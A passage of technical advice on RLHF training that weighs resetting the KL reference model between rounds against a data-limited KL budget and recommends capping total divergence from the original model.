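Resetting the reference gives each round a full KL budget, but the extra comparisons may not justify it. Under the data limit derived by Aouad and colleagues, tripling the number of comparisons raises the largest useful budget by at most 1.1 nats. If the first batch justified 10 nats, three batches of the same size justify about 11, not 30 or 90. That theory assumes a fixed pool of answers, and labels on the newest policy's answers may support a larger budget, but a developer should not assume that every new batch justifies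 another 10 nats.

If the developer has the resources to repeat the optimisation, the best default is to restart with the first reference model and all the valid comparisons. Otherwise, the developer can keep the first reference and continue from the last checkpoint that an independent judge rated as still improving. Resetting the reference makes most sense when the policy has reached its KL budget, fresh labels show that the reward model is still accurate on the policy's answers, and tests of earlier abilities show no loss. The developer should then limit the total KL divergence from the first model as well as the divergence in each round.
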